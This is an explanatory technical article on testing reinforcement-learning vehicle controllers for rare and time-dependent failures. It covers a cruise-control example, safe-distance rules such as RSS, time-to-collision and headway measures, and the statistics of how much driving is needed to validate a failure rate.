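# Long-run reliability testing of reinforcement-learning vehicle controllers

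## The controller, the test and the problem of rare failures

Reinforcement learning is a way of building software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Engineers use this method to produce vehicle controllers, the programs that turn sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. The driving rules are stored in the weights of a neural network rather than written by a person, so engineers learn how the controller behaves mostly by running it. Long-run reliability testing measures how often a finished controller fails over thousands of drives or many hours, and whether it fails more often the longer it drives.

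### How reinforcement learning produces a driving controller

Training is a loop. At each time step, the controller receives an observation, such as the vehicle's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and picks an action. The simulation then advances by a fraction of a second, and the controller receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Researchers call the rule that maps observations to actions a policy. For a vehicle, the policy is the controller.

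Designers choose the reward, which determines what the controller learns to do. Driving rewards typically cover progress, lane keeping, collision avoidance and comfort, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). For example, in *Reinforcement learning for safety-critical control of an automated vehicle* (Thaler, Rammerstorfer and colleagues, 2023), the controller for a four-wheeled test robot receives reward for staying close to a set path at the target speed, loses some when it heads towards a nearby obstacle, and receives a further penalty if it crashes.

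What training maximises is the sum of rewards over time, which researchers call the return. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. The discount matters more for long drives than it may seem. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward one minute away carries about 0.2% of the weight of an immediate one.

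Training proceeds in episodes, each of which starts from a set state and ends at a time limit or an event such as a crash, after which everything resets. Engineers usually freeze the controller after training. *Position* (2026), which argues for controllers that keep learning in service, describes the deployments it discusses as long training followed by a fixed policy. Freezing is convenient for testers because every run then tests the same controller.

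In an open-loop test, the controller sees recorded data, and its commands have no effect on what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out each command and computes the next observation from the result, so if the vehicle drifts too far left, the controller has to continue from that position. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or recovery from mistakes.

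The gap between the two kinds of test is large in practice. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant correlation between how closely a system matched recorded human trajectories and how well it drove in closed-loop simulation. Newer open-loop scores that check for collisions and progress predicted closed-loop performance much better (a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems), but still put some systems in the wrong order. The comparison was not specific to reinforcement-learning controllers, but the reason for the gap does not depend on how a system learned.

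A closed-loop test must also let the controller's own outputs drive the vehicle. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop driving benchmark, includes a default program that turns a system's planned path into steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that this program often replaced the system's own steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. When they switched the replacement off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of one well-known system, UniAD, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of another, VAD, barely changed. A dummy that ignored its sensors and followed the route at constant speed had scored 48.57. If the test rig corrects the controller's mistakes, running the test for longer will not reveal them.

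### A cruise-control agent as the running example

Adaptive cruise control is a good first case because the task is small. One vehicle follows another in a lane, and the controller decides only how hard to accelerate or brake. *Mosaic* (2023), a paper on safety analysis, says safety researchers widely use the cruise-control model released by MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB and Simulink. The set-up below follows MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control*, which uses the learning algorithm DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient).

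The ego vehicle, the one under test, should travel at a driver-set speed of 30 m/s while keeping a safe distance from the lead vehicle. This safe distance grows with the ego vehicle's speed. If the gap is larger than the safe distance, the reference speed is the driver-set speed. If the gap is smaller, the reference speed is the lower of the lead vehicle's speed and the driver-set speed.

The controller receives three observations: the velocity error (reference speed minus own speed), the integral of that error, meaning its running total over time, and the ego vehicle's own speed. The gap itself is not among them, so the controller learns about it only through the reference speed. Its single output is an acceleration between −3 and 2 m/s², which it chooses every 0.1 seconds. At each step the reward is

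r = −(0.1e² + u²) + M

where e is the velocity error, u is the previous acceleration command, and M is 1 when the error is within 0.5 m/s and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore favours holding the reference speed with gentle commands.

An episode lasts at most 60 seconds, or 600 steps. It ends early if the ego vehicle's speed falls below zero or if the vehicles collide, meaning the gap falls below zero. Training takes 500 episodes, so the controller trains on at most eight hours and twenty minutes of simulated driving. The ego vehicle always starts at the 10-metre mark at 20 m/s. The lead vehicle starts at 25 m/s, at a random whole-metre position between 41 and 100 metres.

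The vehicles come from an older example, MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, in which the lead vehicle's acceleration follows a sine wave and each vehicle responds to commands with a lag of about half a second. That example uses a conventional controller, which plans ahead with a model of the two vehicles and keeps the gap above the safe distance throughout the published run. In MathWorks' demonstration of the reinforcement-learning controller, the gap falls below the safe distance after about 30 seconds, and the controller then slows its vehicle to match the lead vehicle's speed. The vehicles do not crash, and the plots look orderly, but the example doesn't define failure, so the run can't be classed as a pass or a fail without choosing a definition.

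The example also has limited randomness. The documented reset changes only the lead vehicle's starting position, which can take sixty values, and the trained controller by default gives the same output for the same input. If the lead vehicle repeats the same sine wave each time, the unmodified example contains only sixty different drives, and a thousand test episodes would mostly repeat them. To measure a failure rate of one in a thousand meaningfully, a tester has to add variation, for instance in the lead vehicle's behaviour.

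### Why average reward hides rare failures

Average return per episode, the usual measure during training, is a poor guide to safety. The cruise-control reward includes no penalty for a collision. A crash only ends the episode, so the controller loses only the reward it would have received in the remaining time. If that reward would have been negative, crashing raises the episode's return.

If a controller earned the maximum of 600 points in 999 episodes and none in one that ended in a collision, its average would be 599.4, only 0.6 points below the maximum. Harmless differences between episodes easily outweigh a change of that size. For example, the error term subtracts 10 points in the first tenth of a second when the lead vehicle starts far away and the initial velocity error is 10 m/s, but only 2.5 points when the lead vehicle starts closer than the safe distance and the error is 5 m/s.

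A heavy penalty for crashing helps less than one would hope, because it affects the measured average only if a crash occurs during the test. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The controller's true average score then depends almost entirely on how often accidents happen, but a test of ordinary length will probably contain none, so the measured average will be misleadingly high. With a small penalty, even a crash that did occur during the test would barely change the average.

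Counting failures directly is better. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator and lists success rate and collision rate among the most common measures. But a count over too few episodes can easily miss rare failures. If a controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each episode, independently of the others, it has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 episodes without a failure.

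A failure rate of one in a thousand episodes is realistic. Uesato and colleagues trained five reinforcement-learning agents to drive on randomly generated tracks in TORCS, a racing simulator, and counted any collision with a wall as a failure. Random testing needed 200 episodes on average to find one collision by the least reliable agent, 1,000 for the median agent and 2,700 for the most reliable. The percentages below follow from those rates.

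| Agent | Episodes per failure | Chance of a clean record over 100 episodes | Chance of a clean record over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least reliable | 200 | 61% | 0.7% |
| Median | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| Most reliable | 2,700 | 96% | 69% |

After 100 episodes without a crash, a tester could hardly tell these agents apart, even though one crashes more than thirteen times as often as another. Uesato and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 controllers for a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. At the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, and the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

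Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, trained their own reinforcement-learning controllers for the cruise-control model itself, with a reward that did penalise breaches of the safe distance, and ran 100 random simulations of 50 seconds each. They kept only systems that never broke their safety requirement in those runs, including three reinforcement-learning cruise controllers. A directed search, which adjusts the lead vehicle's acceleration to push the gap towards a violation, then found violations in all three that the 100 random runs had missed. The best search method succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts against one controller, but in only 1 of 30 against another. These success rates measure how hard the violations were to find deliberately, not how often they would occur in traffic.

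### Failures that become more likely as a run goes on

So far the failures have been rare and no more likely late in a drive than early. Degradation means that the failure rate rises, or the gap to the lead vehicle shrinks relative to the safe distance, as driving time, distance or wear accumulates, even though the controller stays the same.

A little mathematics shows why the difference matters for test design. Write h(t) for the failure rate after t minutes of uninterrupted driving. The chance of completing a run of length T without a failure is

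exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

If h is constant, this becomes exp(−hT), and only total driving time matters. A thousand one-minute episodes are then as likely to expose a failure as one continuous thousand-minute run. The short episodes may even be better, since each can start from a different state, whereas a long run can settle into steady following and stay there.

If h rises with time, the equivalence no longer holds. For example, a controller might never fail in its first ten minutes and then fail at a rate of one per hour. A million one-minute episodes, nearly two years of driving, would record no failures, because each reset returns the vehicle to the failure-free period. A single two-hour run would have an 84% chance of revealing the problem.

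An unchanged controller can perform worse over time because other things change. In the cruise-control example, the integral of the velocity error accumulates from step to step and resets with each episode. On a real vehicle, brakes heat up and tyres wear. Small position errors can also compound, which Wang and colleagues call the snowball effect. They suggest it may explain why systems that score well over four seconds do worse on whole routes, but their data do not isolate it from other causes.

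The clearest demonstration comes from a simulated hopping robot. Pardo and colleagues trained one controller on episodes of 300 steps, rewarded it for distance covered, and included the remaining time in its observations. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out. This is the best possible behaviour within 300 steps, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A second controller trained on episodes of only 200 steps, but with a learning rule that treated the time limit as an interruption rather than the end of the task. It learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. A controller trained on short episodes can therefore keep working well beyond them, and a tester could not have told from the episode lengths which of these two would do so. The cruise-control agent does not observe the time, so it cannot time a risky move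 for the end of an episode in this way. However, its training never went past 60 seconds, and a 60-second test does not show how it behaves after that.

The steps of testing follow from these two problems. A tester first defines failure, decides how much driving is needed to test for the required failure rate, and sets up both repeated episodes and long continuous runs in simulation. The tester then checks the long runs for degradation, searches directly for failures too rare to find by chance, and tests real vehicles on tracks and roads before judging what conclusions all the evidence supports.

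## Defining failure: relative distance, safe distance and related measures

A collision is the plainest failure to count. But collisions are rare, and a controller can follow far too closely for hours without one, so testers also measure how close each drive came to a crash. The basic quantity is the relative distance, the gap between the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle at a given moment. A safe-distance rule gives the smallest acceptable gap at the current speeds, and subtracting it from the actual gap gives the safety margin:

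safety margin = relative distance − safe distance

A margin below zero is a violation. The tester decides before the test which events count as failures: collisions only, every violation, or violations beyond a certain depth or duration.

The gap should run from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the lead vehicle's rear bumper, but simulators often simplify it. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (Kumar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) treats both vehicles as points without length. Two five-metre cars touch when their centres are five metres apart, so a simulator that measures between centres and registers a crash at zero does so five metres too late.

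### Rules for the safe distance

The simplest rule is linear in the ego vehicle's speed:

safe distance = d₀ + Tv

Here d₀ is the standstill gap, T is the time gap and v is the ego vehicle's speed. MathWorks sets d₀ to 10 m and T to 1.4 s in the cruise-control example. The formula does not include the lead vehicle's speed, so at an ego speed of 25 m/s the safe distance is 45 m whether the vehicle ahead is moving at the same speed or standing still.

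Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, starts from braking instead. Its aim is that a vehicle should never cause an accident, which matters for assigning fault, but its distance formula is useful on its own. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique*, give the formula for following another vehicle, which in simpler symbols is

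d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where

- v is the ego vehicle's speed and w the lead vehicle's speed;
- ρ is the ego vehicle's response time;
- a is the greatest acceleration the ego vehicle might apply during that response time;
- b is the braking the ego vehicle will apply at the least once it responds;
- B is the hardest braking the lead vehicle might apply.

The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes, in the worst case that it is still accelerating. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the lead vehicle's stopping distance, which counts in the ego vehicle's favour. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. (Karunakaran and colleagues' text describes a as the front vehicle's acceleration, but their formula adds it to the rear vehicle's speed.)

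Suppose the ego vehicle is 50 m behind a lead vehicle, with the ego travelling at 25 m/s and the lead at 20 m/s. The linear rule requires 10 + 1.4 × 25 = 45 m, so the margin is 5 m and the vehicle passes. Assuming a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², ego braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s², RSS requires 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 − 25.0, or about 75.7 m. The margin is then −25.7 m and the vehicle fails.

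The RSS violation indicates a real danger. If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, 75 m ahead of where the ego vehicle was when the braking began. The ego vehicle covers 12.5 m at constant speed before it responds, then brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the stationary lead vehicle at about 11 m/s (40 km/h).

But the result depends heavily on the constants. If the ego vehicle can reliably brake at 8 m/s², the required distance falls to 31.8 m and the same situation passes. With the cruise-control agent's limits of 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3 m/s² for braking, the required distance rises to about 100 m.

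Published controllers use other rules. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, assume that both vehicles can brake at 10 m/s² and that the ego vehicle responds in 0.3 s. Kumar and colleagues apply emergency braking when the gap falls below a distance based on a 1.5-second response and braking of 4 m/s² by both vehicles. Liu, Ma and Lai (2024), in *Dynamic Car-Following Model with Jerk Suppression for Highway Autonomous Driving*, describe an earlier controller by Zhu and colleagues. Its emergency rule allows for a one-second response and a full stop at 3 m/s², and does not account for the lead vehicle's motion. The table applies each rule to the same situation.

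| Rule | Required gap | Margin at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 18.8 m | +31.3 m |
| Linear rule, 10 m and 1.4 s | 45.0 m | +5.0 m |
| Kumar and colleagues, emergency braking | 65.6 m | −15.6 m |
| RSS with the constants above | 75.7 m | −25.7 m |
| Zhu and colleagues, emergency braking | 129.2 m | −79.2 m |

Kumar and colleagues designed their controller for a speed limit of 15 m/s, so 25 m/s is outside their rule's intended range. Still, the required gap varies almost sevenfold. A violation rate means little without the rule and constants used to calculate it, and rates from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same ones.

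Formulas that compare stopping points can also underestimate the required gap, because they assume the vehicles are closest after both have stopped. If the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead vehicle, the closest moment can come earlier. For example, at the same speeds of 25 m/s for the ego vehicle and 20 m/s for the lead vehicle, the ego vehicle might respond after 0.5 s and brake at 8 m/s² while the lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². Comparing stopping points then gives a required gap of 1.6 m, but the gap shrinks by 9.1 m while both vehicles are still moving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate formula for this case.

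### Measures based on time and braking

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the worked example it is 50/5 = 10 s, which seems safe. Kumar and colleagues penalise values below 4 s and cite thresholds of 1.5 to 5 s from earlier research.

Time to collision assumes that both vehicles keep their current speeds, so it doesn't reflect the danger of a short gap at a small closing speed. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason not to base a controller's safety reward on it. For example, if the ego vehicle is 5 m behind the lead vehicle and travelling at 25 m/s while the lead vehicle travels at 24.9 m/s, the time to collision is 50 s. If the lead vehicle then brakes at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle starts braking at 4 m/s² half a second later, they collide about 1.2 s after the lead vehicle starts braking. At equal speeds, the time to collision is infinite, whatever the gap.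 The measure can also cause false alarms at low speed. A car moving at 0.5 m/s towards a stationary car a metre away has a time to collision of only 2 s but can stop easily.

Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point the lead vehicle has just passed. Researchers usually calculate it as the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, which gives 2 s in the worked example. In the 5-metre case it is 0.2 s, so it detects the tailgating that time to collision misses. But it does not account for closing speed. A two-second headway is ordinary when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed, but requires immediate hard braking when the lead vehicle is stationary. Time headway also breaks down in stop-and-go traffic, as Kumar and colleagues point out, because it grows without limit as the ego vehicle's speed approaches zero.

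Required deceleration is the steady braking that would just bring the ego vehicle down to the lead vehicle's speed before contact:

required deceleration = (v − w)²/(2 × gap)

In the worked example, the required deceleration is 25/100 = 0.25 m/s². A tester can compare this value directly with the vehicle's limit, which is 3 m/s² for the cruise-control agent. However, the calculation leaves out the response time and, like time to collision, any braking by the lead vehicle. If the lead vehicle in the example brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle takes half a second to respond, the ego vehicle must brake at 5 m/s², twenty times the calculated value.

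The measure that Liu and colleagues propose in place of a fixed time to collision has the same weakness. They set a minimum headway that changes with the gap and the lead vehicle's speed. Rearranging their formula shows that the headway is above the minimum exactly when the required deceleration is below 3 m/s². The vehicle following 5 m behind at nearly equal speed therefore also receives no safety penalty here. A separate term in their reward, which favours headways of roughly 1.3 s, would have to discourage such close following.

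When two road users' paths cross, post-encroachment time is the time between one leaving the shared patch of road and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of the lane and the ego vehicle passes the same spot 0.8 s later, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 s. Testers can calculate it only after the event, and it does not describe steady following well because the paths do not cross. It also fails to capture near-collisions that end in hard braking. If the ego vehicle stops a few centimetres from the pedestrian and waits, it reaches the crossing point much later, and the long post-encroachment time makes the encounter look safe. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, Karunakaran and colleagues avoided depending on any one measure by scoring each encounter with RSS, the straight-line distance to the pedestrian and whether a collision occurred.

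### From a moment to a whole run

A one-hour drive sampled every 0.1 seconds produces 36,000 margins, which the tester has to reduce to a few numbers. Two hypothetical drives each cover 90 km in an hour at a steady 25 m/s. In both, the margin is 5 m except during one violation. In the first drive, another vehicle cuts in, and the margin drops immediately to −20 m, then recovers steadily to zero over 6 s. In the second, the controller keeps the vehicle 1 m inside the safe distance for a minute.

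| Summary | Cut-in, 6 s | One metre too close, 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 4.98 m | 4.90 m |
| Minimum margin | −20 m | −1 m |
| Share of time in violation | 0.17% | 1.67% |
| Depth times duration | 60 m·s | 60 m·s |
| Violations per 1,000 km | 11 | 11 |
| 1st percentile of margin | +5 m | −1 m |

Mean margin and mean distance can hide violations, just as average return hides crashes. A drive with no violation would have a mean margin of 5.00 m, and a violation 20 m deep lowers it by half a per cent.

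The other summaries disagree about which drive was worse. The minimum margin ranks the cut-in as worse, but it depends on a single sample and tends to fall as a run gets longer, because there are more chances for a bad moment. Comparing the minimum of a ten-hour run with that of a ten-minute run is unfair to the longer one. The share of time in violation counts one metre too close the same as twenty metres too close. Depth times duration, the area between the margin and zero while the margin is negative, accounts for both depth and duration, but it doesn't distinguish these two drives.

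Violations per 1,000 km is easy to communicate, but it depends on what counts as one violation. If the margin hovers around zero, a single approach can produce dozens of crossings, so the tester needs a rule for merging them, such as counting crossings less than two seconds apart as one violation. Low percentiles avoid this problem. The 1st percentile is the margin exceeded for 99% of the drive, and it varies less from run to run than the minimum does. However, it leaves out any violation that takes up less than 1% of the drive, such as the cut-in.

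Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time, gives a more flexible summary. Wang and colleagues use it to state that the ego vehicle must never collide and never drive backwards. Each rule has a robustness value that is positive when the drive satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it, and the size of the value shows by how much. For a simple condition such as "the margin is at least zero", the value is the margin itself. Joining two conditions with "and" takes the smaller of their values, joining them with "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the smallest value over the run. The robustness of "the margin is always at least zero" is therefore the minimum margin, which is −20 m for the cut-in drive and −1 m for the other.

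The benefit appears when a rule involves timing. Suppose a negative margin must recover within seven seconds. The tester finds the best margin in each seven-second window, and the worst of these is the run's score. The cut-in drive now scores +5 m and passes, while the minute spent one metre too close scores −1 m and fails. This may well be fairer, since the controller restored the gap after a cut-in it did not cause. If a rule combines conditions in different units, such as metres of gap and metres per second of speed, the result depends on how the tester scales them.

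None of these summaries penalises excessive caution, so a parked car scores very well on distance. The reward that Wang and colleagues use for their braking assistant subtracts a point for a collision or for driving backwards and is otherwise zero, so a car that stops and stays put earns the best possible score. Their reward for the cruise controller adds a penalty for driving more slowly than the lead vehicle when the gap is already large enough. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that penalising low times to collision can teach a controller to leave very large gaps, which wastes road space.

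A tester has to report distance together with speed or progress. For example, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, tested their reinforcement-learning controller in light simulated motorway traffic. It crashed or left the road in 31% of episodes, compared with 63% for a conventional planner. But it also drove more slowly, at 23.1 m/s compared with 24.4 m/s, so lower speed may account for some of the difference. A combination of the two methods failed in 21.5% of episodes while averaging 24.6 m/s, so slow driving cannot explain its lower failure rate.

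### When the reward, the stopping rule and the test disagree

Training and testing can apply different distance rules to the same controller. In the cruise-control example, the reward has no distance term and no gap above zero ends an episode, so the agent can follow one metre behind the lead vehicle without direct penalty, as long as it matches the reference speed.

If a tester counts every negative margin as a failure, the agent will fail for reasons that have little to do with how well it learned, because its reference speed drops from 30 m/s only once the gap is already too small. If the lead vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s at that moment, the gap is shrinking by 5 m every second. Braking reduces the safe distance by 1.4 m for each 1 m/s of speed lost, so the agent would have to brake at 5/1.4 = 3.6 m/s² immediately to keep the margin from falling, but its limit is 3 m/s². With gentle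 braking of 1 m/s², which the reward favours, the margin falls to about −6.5 m before it recovers. Once the margin is positive again, the reference speed jumps back to 30 m/s and the cycle can repeat.

Some violations would occur before the agent acts. At the starting speed of 20 m/s the safe distance is 38 m, but the starting gap is a random whole number of metres from 31 to 90, so seven of the sixty possible starts are already violations. Wang and colleagues avoid this by always placing the lead vehicle at least the safe distance ahead, so that the test begins in a state the controller could in principle keep safe.

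The stopping rule also affects the summaries. If an episode ends at a collision, a controller that crashes after ten seconds may accumulate only a few seconds of violation, while one that completes the full minute but stays slightly too close may accumulate fifty. The controller that crashed can then look better by share of time in violation, so collisions need a separate count.

In Kumar and colleagues' design, the reward can favour a following gap that the emergency braking rule prohibits. The reward for efficient following is highest at a gap of 2 m plus 1.5 s times the ego vehicle's speed, which is 24.5 m at 15 m/s. If the lead vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, the time to collision at that gap is 4.9 s, above the 4-second threshold, so there is no safety penalty. But the emergency rule requires 38.1 m at those speeds, so it overrides the controller with full braking. The paper reports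 no collisions on the recorded test drives but does not report how often the override was triggered, so the result reflects the learned controller and the override together.

### What recent studies choose to report

Recent reinforcement-learning papers often use distance rules to train or constrain the controller, then judge it mainly by other measures. Kumar and colleagues come closest to reporting distance directly. They tested on 63 recorded lead-vehicle drives from one junction in Athens and plotted the full distributions of time to collision and gap alongside those of the human drivers. These distributions are more useful than means because they show the most dangerous cases, in which the controllers did about as well as the humans. The controllers had a clear advantage in time to collision only above 16 s, where there is little danger.

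In a further 200-second drive, the lead vehicle twice braked to a stop, at 6 and 5 m/s², both harder than the ego vehicle could brake. The controllers kept a minimum gap of about 2 m. This is a useful check on the worst case, but it covers only one drive.

In Yan and colleagues' study, the controller earns reward for speed during training only while it keeps the required safe distances, and a filter checks its chosen action against the gaps to surrounding vehicles before it is carried out. The tests report the share of episodes without a collision, the average speed and the average reward, none of which shows how often the vehicle was too close. For driving on several lanes, the average reward includes points for keeping a safe distance, but the paper adds them to points for speed and subtracts a penalty for collisions.

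Fischer and colleagues follow a similar pattern in a paper first published at a 2023 conference. During training, they use a cost based on distance and closing speed to mark states as unsafe. In the tests, they count only collisions and leaving the road as costs. They suggest bringing the training cost closer to RSS in future work.

An advantage of counting collisions is that everyone agrees on what a collision is. When failure rates exceed 20%, as in Fischer and colleagues' tests, the counts are also enough to tell the controllers apart. They are insufficient when failures are rare, and the tester loses the information that measuring margins could have provided.

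### Whether the measures predict collisions

That information is valuable only if smaller margins go with more collisions. Every rear-end collision starts as a violation, because the gap has to fall below any positive safe distance before it reaches zero. It is harder to establish how many violations end in collisions. With the constants used earlier, RSS requires 61.6 m between two vehicles both travelling at 25 m/s. Following at a two-second headway (50 m) is therefore a continuous violation, yet drivers do this every day without crashing.

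Wang and colleagues provide some of the more useful evidence because they counted both safe-distance violations and collisions. They trained ten controllers with each of three methods and tested them on 28,037 twenty-second scenarios based on recorded German motorway traffic. For the braking assistant, the collision rate was 4.59% with ordinary training, 2.70% when a second learning agent controlled the lead vehicle adversarially, and 0.015% when a search program looked for scenarios that broke the safety rule. The controllers trained with the search program also spent far fewer time steps inside the safe distance. Neither their reward nor the search rule included safe distance, so the training did not directly aim to reduce violations along with collisions.

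This evidence is encouraging but limited. It compares three training methods and does not test whether a particular drive with a violation is more likely to end in a crash. Part of the agreement is also automatic, since each collision adds time steps in violation.

Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the connection between distance margins and collisions depends on the traffic. One of their comparison controllers picks the highest-valued action that satisfies a safety condition. In ordinary two-lane traffic, all of its test episodes were collision-free, compared with 8.6% for a controller without such a check. When neighbouring vehicles forced their way into its lane, its collision-free share fell to 38.0%. The two controllers differ in more than the safety check, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of keeping a safe distance. The drop in aggressive traffic may occur because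 a large gap to the vehicle ahead offers little protection from one about to enter from the side. Margins recorded in calm traffic may therefore be a poor guide to collisions in aggressive traffic.

Liu and colleagues mention a contrasting case in which Zhu and colleagues' controller had no collisions, but a later evaluation found high safety risks on some sets of recorded drives. Either the risk measures raised false alarms or the drives were too few for the danger to produce a crash. More driving could show which explanation is right, as could a statistical model that estimates crash rates from near misses, if its assumptions hold for the controller under test.

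## Choosing how much driving to test

A collision-free record means little unless the distance driven is known. To decide how much driving to test, a tester first needs a target failure rate, which they can derive from the planned use. If 1,000 cars with the same controller each cover 15,000 km a year, one failure per million kilometres means fifteen failures a year across the fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a similar calculation for aircraft in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. At the usual limit for critical systems, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, there is about a one in ten chance of a single such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

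The tester then needs enough driving that a controller worse than the target would very probably have failed.

### From a target rate to a distance

Suppose each episode ends in failure with probability p, independently of the others. The number of failures in M episodes then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = [M! / (k!(M − k)!)] × pᵏ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ

If each episode independently fails with probability p, the probability of M episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ᴹ. To find the highest p that such a record leaves plausible, the tester sets this expression to 0.05 and solves for p. When p is small, (1 − p)ᴹ is close to e^(−pM), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the answer is about 3/M. By the exact formula, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 episodes takes 2,995 episodes without a failure.

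For long drives, distance is a more natural unit than episodes. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show how to get from one to the other. Software of this kind makes many decisions a second, each with a tiny chance p of failure. With K decisions per unit of time, the chance of a failure by time t is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, which is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Kpt). The cruise-control agent decides ten times a second, so a million kilometres at 25 m/s contains 400 million decisions. The tester can stop counting decisions and use a failure rate λ per kilometre. Failures over a distance d then follow the Poisson distribution:

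P(k failures) = e^(−λd)(λd)ᵏ / k!

If the controller drives a distance d without a failure, setting e^(−λd) to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3.0/d on the failure rate λ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one failure per million kilometres, the tester needs 3.0 million km without a failure.

If failures occur, the bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) states this rule for the binomial case, and the same rule applies to distance. The table gives the distance required for each number of failures that the tester decides in advance to allow. The last two columns give the chance that a controller better than the target passes.

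| Failures allowed | Distance needed | Chance of passing at half the target rate | Chance of passing at a fifth of the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4.7 million km | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 6.3 million km | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 10.5 million km | 57% | 98% |

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects almost half of the controllers that are five times better than required. A developer who expects an occasional failure is better off planning a longer test that allows some.

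A 95% confidence level means that a controller that fails once per million kilometres, or more often, would pass the test at most 5% of the time. A controller that has passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the target, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to meet the target before the test. Testers can choose a different confidence level. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. That would cut the required distance from 3.0 million km to 0.7 million km, while 99% would raise it to 4.6 million km.

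At 25 m/s, one car would need nearly four years to drive 3.0 million km. A hundred simulations, each running ten times faster than real time, would need about 33 hours.

### Estimating a rate and comparing controllers

Showing that a rate is below a limit is much cheaper than measuring it. A count of x failures varies by about √x from one test to another, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√x. To estimate the rate to within a fraction δ at 95% confidence, Kalra and Paddock give the number of failures needed as

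x = (1.96/δ)²

The formula gives 96 failures for an error of 20% and 384 for an error of 10%. At one failure per million kilometres, the tester would have to drive 96 million km for the 20% estimate, about 32 times as far as for the zero-failure test. The formula uses an approximation that works for more than about 30 failures.

The number of runs needed depends on how common the event is. Dietrich and colleagues simulated a car that has to brake behind another, using a conventional model instead of a learned controller, and estimated a collision probability of 0.00845 from 100 million runs. The error was near 0.2%, and about 11,400 runs would have been enough for an error of 20%. If the true probability had been one in a million, 100 million runs would have produced about 100 collisions and an error of 20%.

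A tester can compare two controllers by driving each the same distance and counting its failures. If the failure rates are equal, each failure is equally likely to come from either controller. If one controller fails half as often as the other, it accounts for a third of the failures. Distinguishing these two cases takes about 54 failures in total, for a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting this one. At rates of 1 and 0.5 failures per million kilometres, each controller would need to drive about 36 million km.

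Smaller differences take far more driving to detect. If one controller fails 20% less often than another, the tester must drive each about 277 million km and observe about 500 failures. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing the same improvement over a benchmark whose failure rate is known exactly would take only 124 million km, but they point out that real benchmarks are estimates too. The median and most reliable of Uesato and colleagues' racing agents differed by more than 20%, so telling them apart would take only about 30 crashes in total, or a little over 20,000 episodes per agent.

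Running two controllers on the same seeds can reduce the amount of driving needed to compare them. The tester then compares the results drive by drive, and the difficulty of each drive affects both controllers equally.

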